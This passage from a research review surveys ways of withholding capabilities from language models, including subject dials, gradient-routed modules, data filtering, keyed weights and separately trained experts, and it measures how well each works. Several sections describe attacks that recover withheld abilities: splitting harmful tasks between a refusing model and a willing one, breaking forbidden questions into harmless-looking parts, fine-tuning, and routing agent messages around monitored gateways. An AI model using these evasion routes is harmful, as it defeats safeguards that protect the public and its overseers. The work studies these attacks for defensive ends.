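Vanagas and colleagues built the dials into Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. The 84 dials have ten levels each, which makes 10⁸⁴ possible profiles, so they measured the dials one at a time and searched among promising combinations. The whole process took about 45 hours of computing on single graphics cards. They then repeated it on SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same size from a different family.

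They looked for three profiles to suppress hazardous knowledge, one each for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They tested each with four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. They also measured each profile's effect on neighbouring subjects such as college biology, on distant ones such as philosophy and US history, and on the model's ability to predict ordinary text, which they allowed to get at most 10% worse.

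Before measuring anything, they split every set of questions into two halves. The search used only one half, and they looked at the other half once, at the end. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for the profile aimed at each subject.

| Subject | Qwen3, search half | Qwen3, held-out half | SmolLM2, search half | SmolLM2, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 10.1 | 6.1 |
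| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 7.4 | −4.1 (accuracy rose) |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 (accuracy rose) | 7.9 | 2.5 |

Most of the effect disappeared on held-out questions, which were not used in the search, and what remained was far too small to remove a subject. Qwen3 answered about 65% of the held-out biology questions correctly with all its dials up, and about 61% under the biology profile. Qwen3's cybersecurity profile and all three SmolLM2 profiles went over the limit on text prediction, and the Qwen3 profile also achieved nothing.

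The Qwen3 profiles were also not specific to their subjects. On held-out questions, biology scores fell by 3.8 points under the biology profile, 3.9 under the chemistry profile and 3.8 under the cybersecurity profile. A user "without biology" was therefore about as good at biology as a user "without cybersecurity". The theory of pooling is sound, but these two users would have gained very little by pooling their access.

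The measured joins fit this picture. For Qwen3, the biology and chemistry profiles share two turned-down dials, and their join scored 3.0 points below the full model on biology and 1.2 points below it on chemistry. All the other joins were the full model, because their profiles share no turned-down dial. Vanagas and colleagues measured these joins by setting the dials, not by having two people or two agents pool their answers.

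Combining restrictions on one user worked roughly as the theory predicts. In 35 of 180 comparisons between a combination and one of its component profiles, the combination suppressed accuracy less on the held-out half, by at most 2.4 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. On average, combining profiles deepened suppression by 2.8 points for biology and chemistry and 1.8 points for cybersecurity. However, the assumption behind the theory does not always hold. In 383 of 2,016 measurements, turning down a single dial raised accuracy on some subject, by as much as 4.3 points.

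Combining profiles made the models less useful, in the way that the margin example suggests. Qwen3 correctly answered 92 questions in neighbouring subjects under each of the biology and chemistry profiles alone, but got three of them wrong when both applied. Every combination of the three main Qwen3 profiles made text prediction 18% to 37% worse, which exceeded the limit. The clearest case was SmolLM2. None of its three profiles alone changed accuracy on the distant subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points.

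A profile might remove knowledge or only stop the model from stating it. To test this, Vanagas and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recover answers from the model's internal activity. On held-out questions, the knowledge the classifier could recover had fallen about as much as the knowledge shown in the model's answers, which suggests removal, at least as far as a simple classifier can detect. They had also predicted that profiles which merely hide knowledge would lose some of their effect when combined with others, so that a developer could identify them from answers alone. The search half supported this prediction, with a correlation of 0.88, but on the held-out half the correlation was −0.39, and they report the detector as a failure.

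These results are average accuracies on fixed questions. Nobody has tested the scheme against a determined user, who would rephrase, retry and look for the cases where the restriction is weakest. The scheme also protects a model only if customers reach it through an interface, because someone who has the weights can turn every dial up or retrain the model. Both models are about a thousandth of the size of leading commercial ones, and it is not known whether dials in a much larger model would separate subjects more cleanly.

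### Abilities that need both halves

When the hospital and the security firm forward questions, each gets answers that the other already had, and together they may be able to do something that neither could do before. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the smallest possible case, in which anyone with two permitted abilities gains a forbidden third. Two agents that each have a different one of the permitted abilities are safe alone but unsafe together. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, likewise conclude that agents proved safe individually can behave unsafely as a group.

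Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and offers a way to apply it, which is to list what the members of a group can do, apply every rule that fits, add the new abilities to the list, and repeat until nothing changes. Suppose biology and programming together yield a design tool, and the design tool and laboratory access together yield a weapon. A biologist and a programmer can get the design tool but not the weapon. Pairing either of them with someone who has laboratory access yields nothing new. All three people together can get the weapon, so a developer who checked only pairs would have approved a dangerous group.

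Here the smallest dangerous set of starting abilities is biology, programming and laboratory access. In general, a group is unsafe exactly when its combined abilities include one of these smallest dangerous sets, so a developer with a full list of them could check any group quickly. The developer can test whether a given set is one of them by running the procedure once on the whole set and once more with each ability left out in turn. Spera therefore appears to be mistaken in saying that recognising such a set is computationally intractable in general. Listing all of them is harder, since their number can grow exponentially with the number of abilities.

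Rules of this kind are common in ordinary work. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI agents used several tools, and 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results at once. The tasks were harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often such steps lead to a forbidden ability. Spera works at a company and has a provisional patent on the method. The analysis also assumes that an agent either has an ability or lacks it, but a real model is somewhat good at many things, and nobody has a complete set of rules for what its abilities can produce in combination.

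The weapon in this example requires both biology and programming. A developer who uses profiles can't withhold the ability to make it by turning off biology for one customer and programming for another, because the two customers may recover the full model by pooling their access. The developer would have to make the full model incapable of producing the weapon, or withhold either biology or programming from everyone.

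### General capability from many limited agents

If limited agents can combine into a dangerous specialist, enough of them might combine into something general. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear this way. They call the idea "patchwork AGI". They build on Drexler's collection of bounded services, but worry about collections that become general without anyone planning it.

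Their example is a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B, which can search, for news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings. Agent D, which can run programs, looks for trends in those figures, and A writes up the result. Together, the four can produce an analysis that none could produce alone.

They expect such arrangements to become more common for economic reasons. A leading general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper agents that are good enough at one thing. The instructions and tools that improve an agent in its own field tend to make it less general, so the market fills with agents whose skills complement each other. Common communication standards then let agents find and hire one another. General ability might build up gradually as more agents join, or appear suddenly when someone introduces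 a better coordinator for matching tasks to agents. It might not need a coordinator if agents can buy skills from each other directly.

Tomašev and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and report no experiments. The financial example supports it less than it seems to, because the four agents differ mainly in their tools. One capable agent with a search engine, a document reader and a programming environment could probably write the report alone. The case for groups also rested partly on the weakness of single models. When the paper appeared, most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The strongest models now often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so a single system may well become general before any patchwork does.

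Tomašev and colleagues raise several difficulties with their own argument. It concerns large future networks of agents, not present ones. If connecting agents stays expensive, the networks will remain sparse and general ability will come later or not at all. People may also fill gaps in what the agents can do, and with enough human help almost any group of agents would count as general. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a group as general if it hires people for narrow jobs, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinate the work.

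It would also be hard to tell when a patchwork of systems had become general, since there is no single system to test. One suggestion is to watch for groups that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across a wide range of fields, and for clusters of agents that keep working together.

Their proposed safeguards apply mostly to the connections between agents. For instance, an agent that runs programs would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway to reach an agent with access to data. They argue that regulating these visible exchanges may be easier than aligning the hidden reasoning of one large system. They concede that the agents are valuable because they can affect the outside world, and that every channel for doing so is a possible leak. For example, two agents that can post to the same public website could exchange their results there without using the gateway.

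## Experiments: training models whose parts can be withheld

The dials that Vanagas and colleagues tested work on finished models, in which training has already spread each subject across many weights. That is probably why turning the dials down removed so little knowledge of biology and damaged so much else. A developer who is still training a model can instead try to control which weights store each subject.

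Roland and colleagues, most of whom work at the company AE Studio, do this with *gradient-routed auxiliary modules*, or GRAM.

### Deciding where knowledge goes

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, a group of artificial neurons that transforms the signal passing through it. GRAM keeps this block as the *core* and adds a small module beside it for each subject the developer might want to withhold. In the main experiment, each module is a tenth as wide as the core. The layer adds the outputs of the active modules to the core's output and passes on the sum.

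The training text comes in batches, and each batch has a subject label. In ordinary training, the model predicts every token in a batch, and the training program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. It calculates these adjustments from quantities called gradients. GRAM restricts which weights the program may adjust:

1. On a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module make the predictions together. The program always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the core only half of the time.
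2. On a batch of general text, the program always adjusts the core. In one batch out of five, it also activates a module chosen at random, so that the core learns to work with or without one.
3. Inactive modules contribute nothing to a batch and do not change.
4. When the finished model serves a customer who has no access to virology, the operator leaves the virology module out of the sum.

### The compute ratio

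Roland and colleagues measure their models by *loss*. A model's loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that token before seeing it. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one twentieth gives a loss of 3.0. The average loss over many tokens measures how badly the model predicts a kind of text.

A difference of 0.1 in loss is hard to interpret, because it may take little extra training to achieve on one subject and a great deal on another. So Roland and colleagues convert losses into amounts of training. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record how its loss falls. If L(s) is the baseline's loss after s steps, the *compute ratio* of another model is

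L⁻¹(that model's loss) ÷ L⁻¹(the baseline's final loss).

Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps. If a model without the virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 60,000 steps, its compute ratio on virology is 0.6. The developer wants ratios near 1 on permitted subjects and as low as possible on withheld ones. A ratio can exceed 1 if a model does better than the finished baseline.

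Models improve quickly at first and then slowly, so a compute ratio of 0.6 does not mean that the model has 60% of the knowledge. If loss fell in proportion to the amount of training raised to the power −0.1 (an exponent chosen for illustration), the loss after 60% of the training would be only about 5% above the final loss. A much lower compute ratio can therefore make the model only slightly worse at prediction. Neither the ratio nor the loss measures whether someone could use the model to do something dangerous.

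### Children's stories

The first test used two million short computer-generated children's stories on 48 topics and models with 26 million parameters. Four of the topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, got a module each. The other 44 served as general text. For comparison, Roland and colleagues used data filtering to train five models, one on the general topics alone and four on the general topics plus a different special topic each.

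They also tried three methods that need less compute. *Adapters* are small sets of extra weights. The developer trains a general model, freezes it, and then trains each adapter on one topic. *Unlearning* takes a model that has learned everything and trains it to do badly on the unwanted topics. *DEMix* gives each kind of text its own block in every layer, with no shared core block. The table shows average compute ratios. For the last column, the researchers gave each model a little further training, or *fine-tuning*, on 128 samples from each removed topic to see how much of the removed knowledge came back.

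| Method | General topics | Retained special topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM came close to data filtering in every column. Unlearning removed less knowledge to begin with, and fine-tuning restored nearly all of what it had removed. DEMix did badly at everything because a block trained only on deadline stories has to learn English from them as well. A developer who trained a specialist model only on the small amount of text available in its subject would face the same difficulty.

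The removed topics kept surprisingly high ratios. In one comparison, the ratio for deadline stories was 0.61 under GRAM and 0.65 under data filtering, although the filtered model had never seen a story with that label. To predict such a story, a model mostly needs grammar, common words and the way children's stories usually go, all of which it learns from the other topics. The filtered model therefore shows roughly how far removal can go without damaging the model's other knowledge. GRAM's slightly lower score may come from its slightly weaker core rather than from more thorough removal.

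The models' stories show the difference more clearly than the ratios. Roland and colleagues gave each model an opening in which a boy named Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module active, the GRAM model had him find a small glowing alien in his yard. Without the module, it had him look out and see tiny robots working in the fields. The second story was still coherent, and its subject was still close to aliens.

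By choosing how often special-topic batches adjust the core, the developer trades stronger removal against better performance on the remaining topics. When these batches never adjusted the core, removed topics fell to 0.69, but general topics scored only 0.90 and retained ones 0.88. When they always did, general topics rose to 0.97 and retained ones to 1.04, but removed topics scored 0.89, and fine-tuning restored them to 0.97. The number of modules mattered less. With twenty special topics instead of four, the core did about as well, though removal was somewhat weaker.

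### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a rare programming language. The Lisp code stood in for a company's private code. The general text included papers on other subjects in the same format. Without these, a module might have scored well just by learning what a scientific paper looks like.

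GRAM again matched data filtering closely on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. Virology reached a ratio of about 0.98 with its module active. Data filtering needed five training runs to produce five capability profiles, while GRAM needed one, which took no more compute than training the baseline. Roland and colleagues report this as a fivefold saving. The four modules together add roughly a quarter to the number of weights the developer must store, although a customer with one special subject uses only one of them.

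Like GRAM, adapters needed only one run's worth of computing, and they matched GRAM on most measures in this test. GRAM did better when several subjects were active at once. Its scores on retained subjects stayed the same with all four modules on, even though it had never trained that way, whereas adapters generally got worse when combined. A developer who sells many of the sixteen possible combinations of four modules therefore has a reason to prefer GRAM.

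GRAM also handled missing labels better. In a test with models half the size, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data. Data filtering and adapters then had to treat unlabelled virology papers as general text, and the ratio for removed subjects rose to 0.85 under both methods. Under GRAM it was 0.60, with a small loss on general text (0.96 against 0.99). This is probably because a module that has started to specialise in virology responds most strongly to virology papers, so it absorbs most of the knowledge in unlabelled ones.

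*Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the technique, had already found a similar effect, in which the removal reached well beyond the words it targeted. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers steered only 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into a reserved group of neurons. After they removed those neurons and retrained the model on virology text, its loss was still 0.182 higher than before on hazardous biology papers, but only 0.032 higher on general educational text.

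Roland and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore a missing subject in the 800-million-parameter models by fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens from that subject, for up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted about as well as data filtering, and unlearning again lost most of its effect. The attack was small, using only about 1.3% as many tokens as the baseline's training text contained on each subject. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more text or computing power could recover part of the missing knowledge even from a filtered model.

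### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, training the larger models on more text. GRAM, adapters and data filtering gave similar results at every size. As the models grew, their ratios held steady on general text and on virology, the retained subject, but fell further on removed subjects. A small baseline mostly learns general features of language from its nuclear physics papers, and a model without those papers can learn the same features from other text. Once a baseline is large enough to have learned those features already, it also learns the physics itself, which the other model can't learn from general text.

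This is encouraging for developers of much larger models, though the trend for recovery is harder to interpret. Every model was fine-tuned on the same half a million tokens. For the smallest model, that was about a fifth of the text on a subject used to train the baseline, and for the largest, about 0.2%. Larger models may therefore look more resistant partly because the attack was proportionally weaker.

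The results for the two largest sizes also come from single runs. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they combined updates from several batches. Leading commercial models are more than 200 times larger, and their developers train them at length in a second stage to follow instructions and use tools. Roland and colleagues do not know whether that stage would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules.

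### When the missing facts are in the prompt

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering against heavier attacks. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the initial training text. The strict version discarded all of these, while a milder version used a small classifier to review some of them and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

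A model can beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test without the knowledge being tested, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, when chance is 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

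The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology over 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance at the end, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. One competing method, *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous text, stopped working even after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

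The whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, and a determined group could easily run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good text would be harder for an attacker to get than computing time. The biology documents and other material they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to prepare. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much effort an attacker would need to assemble an effective collection of text on real weapons.

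An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights, but the models could still read and reason about facts in the prompt. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods work better together, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

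This matters for any partition in which components exchange messages, because a programming component trained without virology papers can still use whatever the virology component sends it. O'Brien and colleagues see a use for the same property, at least when the developer keeps the weights. The developer could give everyone the same filtered model and have it consult a separate database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. The developer would then guard the database instead of maintaining a second model.

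Filtering also seems to work better for some capabilities than for others. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. If they are right, a partition built on filtering could withhold knowledge of virology from a model but would do little to stop it from being willing to deceive.

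### Reserving part of an ordinary network

The main practical difficulty with filtering is deciding what to filter. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier from O'Brien and colleagues that catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer who discards everything it flags loses useful text, and one who is more selective lets some of the hazardous material through.

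Their alternative, *selective gradient masking*, closely resembles GRAM but adds no modules. It reserves a small part of the existing network for biology, the subject to be removed. When a text is clearly about biology, the training program adjusts only the reserved weights. When a text is clearly about something else, the program temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. When the subject is unclear, it trains all the weights normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently, or keeps one copy of the model with them and one without.

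Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, where articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the text. They compared masking with a weak filter, which dropped those articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. The masked model was better at the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, but worse than the weakly filtered one. It also learned general material more slowly, as if it had been trained with 5% to 6% less compute.

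Retraining the masked model to the ordinary model's level in biology took 350 steps, the same as for the strict filter and slightly more than for the weak one. A model treated with a leading unlearning method took 50 steps. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, and the original training text contained only about 137 million. The attacker therefore had to teach the masked model biology almost from the beginning, but anyone can get the text to do this from Wikipedia.

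In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues measured how much the rest of the network learns from mislabelled text. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, and then tried to remove the Spanish. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from fewer than one million tokens. A filter that missed the same text would have let all 144 million tokens through. The leakage also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but even the largest was too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so the researchers had to measure loss instead.

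### Restricting a model at the moment of use

GRAM's operator chooses among a few modules. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) wanted finer control. Their paper, *No More, No Less*, introduced the kind of dials that Vanagas and colleagues later used to combine restrictions in one model. Their design follows the principle of least privilege from computer security, under which every user and program gets only the access it needs. One part of the service examines each request, another decides how much of the model to make available, and a third sets the dials accordingly.

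The first test of the dials used a billion-parameter model to check whether brackets match. As the dials were turned down, the model failed on the hardest examples first and kept solving the easy ones. A service that started at a low setting and raised it only when the model was unsure reached the same accuracy using less of the network on average, though hard examples took several attempts. The dials thus worked well for limiting the difficulty of problems the model can solve, but they did not withhold a subject, since a dangerous question may be easy.

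In a model with half a billion parameters, Rauba and colleagues also found settings that lowered scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, with little change elsewhere. They call their evidence for selective restriction "overwhelming", but that is hard to accept because most of the effect vanished when Vanagas and colleagues later tested it on questions that had not been used to find the settings. Rauba and colleagues also warn that clever prompts or fine-tuning may recover what the settings suppress.

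### Weights that need a key

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to publish a model's weights while reserving part of its ability for authorised users. Its *tiered language models* have a secret key, which is a list of swaps to make within the network. For example, a neuron in the third layer might change places with one in the ninth. The published weights work as an ordinary model, but users who first make the swaps, which involve about 5% of the weights, get a more capable one.

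The swaps would ruin a model that had not been prepared for them, so El Feghali and colleagues train both arrangements on public text from the start. They then train the rearranged version on private material, adjusting only the swappable weights and penalizing any change in how the public version behaves. This takes about 5% more computing, and the public version needs roughly 6% more training steps to match an ordinary model.

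In tests on models with up to 650 million parameters, the version with the key learned Spanish and the public version did not. A smaller model memorised 400 invented facts about people and recalled all of them with the key and none without it. Earlier schemes put a password in the prompt, which a little fine-tuning could bypass. To test whether the key was harder to bypass, El Feghali and colleagues trained the public version on half of the invented biographies. It learned that half but recalled nothing from the other half, even after 100 passes. Applying only part of the key did not help until more than 90% of the swaps were correct.

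The biographies make a rather easy test for the defender. They are unrelated facts, so learning half of them gives no clue to the rest. The parts of a skill are much more closely related, so an attacker who taught the public version some Spanish might restore more of the language than he taught. El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks, all on the biographies. One used the sizes of the weights to identify, with moderate accuracy, which ones take part in the swaps, but not where they should go. Unlike secret sharing, the method also has no mathematical proof of security.

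This is the only method in this section meant to stop someone who steals the complete file from getting the model's full abilities. The protection depends entirely on the key, which for a model with 100 billion parameters would be smaller than 300 kilobytes. An authorised user could e-mail it to someone else, and the developer would have no way to lock the published copies again.

### Company documents

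A company may want a model that has learned from all its departments' documents but doesn't reveal one department's secrets to another. Training a separate model for each department would be safe, but each would have little training data. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) instead trains two models, each on about half of the departments, and allows a word only if both models give it a reasonably high probability.

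Suppose the next word is one of 100 surnames, and one of them belongs to a secret client. The first model was trained on the client's file and gives that name a probability of 90.1% and each of the others 0.1%. The second model was not, and gives every name 1%. DOMBA first divides each model's probabilities by that model's typical probability (their geometric mean), which makes the two models comparable. The secret name then scores about 842 in the first model and 1 in the second, while every other name scores about 0.93 and 1. DOMBA takes the lower score for each name and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The secret name ends up with 1.07%, compared with about 1% for each of the others. Averaging the two models' original probabilities would have given it about 46%.

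For each department, Segal and colleagues then fine-tune whichever model was not trained on its documents, so that both models have learned from them. They tested the method on film reviews and recipes, treating each film or type of dish as a department. They measured performance by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On recipes that the user was allowed to see, a single model trained on everything scored 15.6, DOMBA 16.9, and separate models 27.9. The ranking was the same for film reviews.

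To measure leakage, Segal and colleagues tried to tell real secrets from false ones by the probabilities the models assigned to each. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is complete success. Against the single model, the attack scored 0.81 on recipes and 0.83 on films. Against DOMBA it scored 0.54 and 0.62, so some information still leaked.

DOMBA requires running two models for every answer, and it fails if a secret appears in both halves of the documents. The company therefore has to split its departments so that any two that share a secret are in the same half, which is impossible if a chain of shared secrets links them all. DOMBA protects facts but not skills, so if both models have learned to write persuasive letters, the combination will write them too. The test models had 117 million parameters, and Segal and colleagues chose an old model so that it would not already know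 the films.

### Experts trained apart and joined later

Data owners sometimes do not trust each other enough to pool their data. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), each owner trains a part of the model, called an expert, on its own data and contributes only the finished weights. The developer joins these experts to one trained on public text, without training them together. Whoever runs the model can leave out any expert, for instance when a licence does not cover a certain use. Adding the experts improved results by 41% on average over the public expert alone. The combined model also did better than a standard model of the same design trained on all the data with the same computing power.

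This is the best performance result among these experiments, since dividing the training apparently did not make the model worse. But the owners wanted to keep their data local, and the finished model still combines everything the experts learned. *FlexOlmo* also froze the shared layers while each expert trained, which helps keep one owner's material out of the parts everyone uses.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that freezing the shared layers no longer works in the later stage of training, when models learn to chat, follow instructions and use tools. Its method lets each expert change the shared layers and then averages the different versions. This helps performance, but it leaves a little of every expert's training in layers that stay in place when the operator removes the expert. A developer who wanted to withhold a capability this way would have to test how much of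 it remained.

In the experiments, training an expert only on its own subject also badly damaged its general abilities. Mixing in general examples prevented this, so each expert had to be trained partly on the same material as the others.

### Retraining and copying

The methods differ most in what they offer against someone who can alter the weights.

| Method | What the developer can withhold | Measured cost | Result of retraining |
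|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | A subject, from everyone who uses that model | No clear loss elsewhere, but a training run for each profile | Substantial resistance after 10,000 steps |
| GRAM | Any combination of modules | One training run, with more weights to store | About as resistant as filtering, against a small attack |
| Selective gradient masking | One subject | 5% to 6% of computing | Seven times as many steps as after unlearning |
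| Least-privilege dials | Difficult problems, and perhaps subjects | Extra attempts on hard requests | Recovery possible, as its designers warn |
| Tiered models | Skills or facts, from anyone without the key | About 5% more computing | No hidden facts recovered |
| DOMBA | Facts that only one half of the company knows | Two models for every answer | No protection, since each model contains its half's secrets |

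For GRAM and selective gradient masking, the results in the last column apply only to a copy from which the developer has deleted the withheld part. Someone who steals the developer's complete copy already has that part and does not need to recover it.

None of the experiments above trained a student model on a divided model's answers, so they don't measure resistance to distillation. With the virology module active, a GRAM model predicts virology text almost as well as an ordinary model, so its answers are presumably almost as useful for training a student. Without the module, its answers should teach the student no more virology than the core contains. Roland and colleagues' models are small enough that this could be tested with little compute, by training one student on answers given with the module and another on answers given without it.

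## Experiments: rebuilding a withheld capability from permitted parts

A customer whose model lacks the virology module can still question other models, break a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless, or collect facts from several agents that are each allowed to share them. Several research groups have measured how well these methods work.

### A strong model and a willing one

An early demonstration, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), paired a strong commercial model that refuses harmful requests with a weak open model that seldom refuses but lacks skill. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy, harmful one. An attacker can give the difficult part to the strong model and the harmful part to the weak one without making the strong model break its rules.

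Some tasks are easy for a person to divide. To get a program with a deliberate security flaw, the researchers had the strong model write a secure program and the weak one add the flaw. They divided the task of creating explicit images in a similar way. When there was no obvious way to divide a task, the weak model proposed three related but harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples for the original task. The researchers used this automated method for hacking scripts and for tweets meant to turn particular people against a politician.

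Dividing a task might help even if one model did all the parts, so Jones and colleagues also tested single models on the divided task. The table gives the better of each single model's results with and without the division.

| Task | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a planted flaw | Llama 2 70B: 3.3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 42.7% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 2% | DALL-E 3: 0% | 30% |
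| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B: 10.8% | Claude 3 Opus: 1.5% | 21.5% |

The pair also did better on the tweets, and its advantage grew from 5% to 33% when the same tweets had to sway two people instead of one. That test was artificial, since GPT-4 stood in for the people. Jones and colleagues, who published the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, also acknowledge that a model wrote the programming tasks, that GPT-4 judged the results, and that better jailbreaks might have worked as well as the pairs did.

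These two models differed mainly in skill and willingness, whereas dividing models by subject makes them differ in knowledge. Jones and colleagues expect the same problem with models that have different information, tools or specialities. The weak model also runs on the attacker's own computer, where no provider can monitor it. Vanagas and colleagues propose that a developer test the combined profiles of all its customers, but no developer can list every model that a customer might run at home.

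### How much a harmless answer gives away

A test for refusals checks whether a model produced something forbidden. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) measure how much closer a model's answers bring someone to forbidden knowledge, even if every answer is acceptable. Suppose someone gives the correct answer to a forbidden question the probability p before talking to the model and p′ afterwards. The leakage is

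p′ × log(p′ ÷ p).

The logarithm measures how many times more likely the correct answer now seems. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the second person still thinks the correct answer is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying by p′ accounts for this, so the leakage (with natural logarithms) is 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

Suppose a company keeps a valuable shipment in one of four warehouses and won't say which. An outsider gives each warehouse a 25% probability. He then asks three permitted questions, about repairs, opening hours and floor space, and each answer rules out one warehouse.

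| Answers received | Probability of the right warehouse | Leakage so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 |
| One | 1/3 | 0.10 |
| Two | 1/2 | 0.35 |
| Three | 1 | 1.39 |

Any one of these answers leaks 0.10 by itself. Together they leak 1.39, nearly five times the sum of the three separate figures.

Glukhov and colleagues call a provider's safeguard adequate if one exchange leaks at most a small amount ε on average, even to the attacker who stands to learn most from it. They prove that k exchanges then leak at most kε, plus a term for how much the answers depend on each other. In the warehouse example, an attacker who has already ruled out two warehouses learns 0.69 from the last answer, seven times what a newcomer would learn. A company that set ε by testing newcomers would therefore badly underestimate the danger.

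The bound also guarantees low total leakage only if each answer leaks very little. If the extra term is zero and the provider wants total leakage below 0.5 over 100 exchanges, each answer must leak less than 0.005. If an attacker can ask without limit, kε eventually exceeds any total the provider chooses, and the bound no longer guarantees that total, though actual leakage may stay lower.

This protection also limits what honest users can learn. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the limit is at most ε plus an amount that depends on how separate the user's question is from the forbidden one. Someone asking about tax law need not be affected, because knowing how to make a weapon doesn't settle any question of tax. But if the forbidden knowledge would almost answer a vaccine researcher's question, the researcher can usually learn little more than ε. The same dual-use dilemma applies to any safeguard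 that meets the definition.

In the experiment, small open models tried to answer 744 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that safety filters had flagged. A small model could ask a much larger, filter-protected model up to six questions of its own. On average, it gained more information by splitting the original question than by using PAIR, a common automated jailbreak, and it set off the filters less often.

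Splitting worked about as well on a large Llama model after the researchers had applied an unlearning method that cut its score on hazardous questions from 66% to 37.5%, where guessing gives 25%. They had not tuned the method for this model, so it probably removed far less than it could have. Still, the result suggests that after a subject is partly removed, a model's answers to neighbouring questions can contain useful material.

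### Harder questions and newer models

Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, two of the strong models that people would want to protect, answer more than 99.9% of the questions in the collection that Glukhov and colleagues drew on, so an attacker has no reason to split those questions into parts. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) therefore built a harder test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing questions to make them more dangerous, then kept those that Claude models refused, that several less restricted strong models gave the same answer to, and that weak models usually got wrong. About 1% of the candidates met all three criteria, leaving 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

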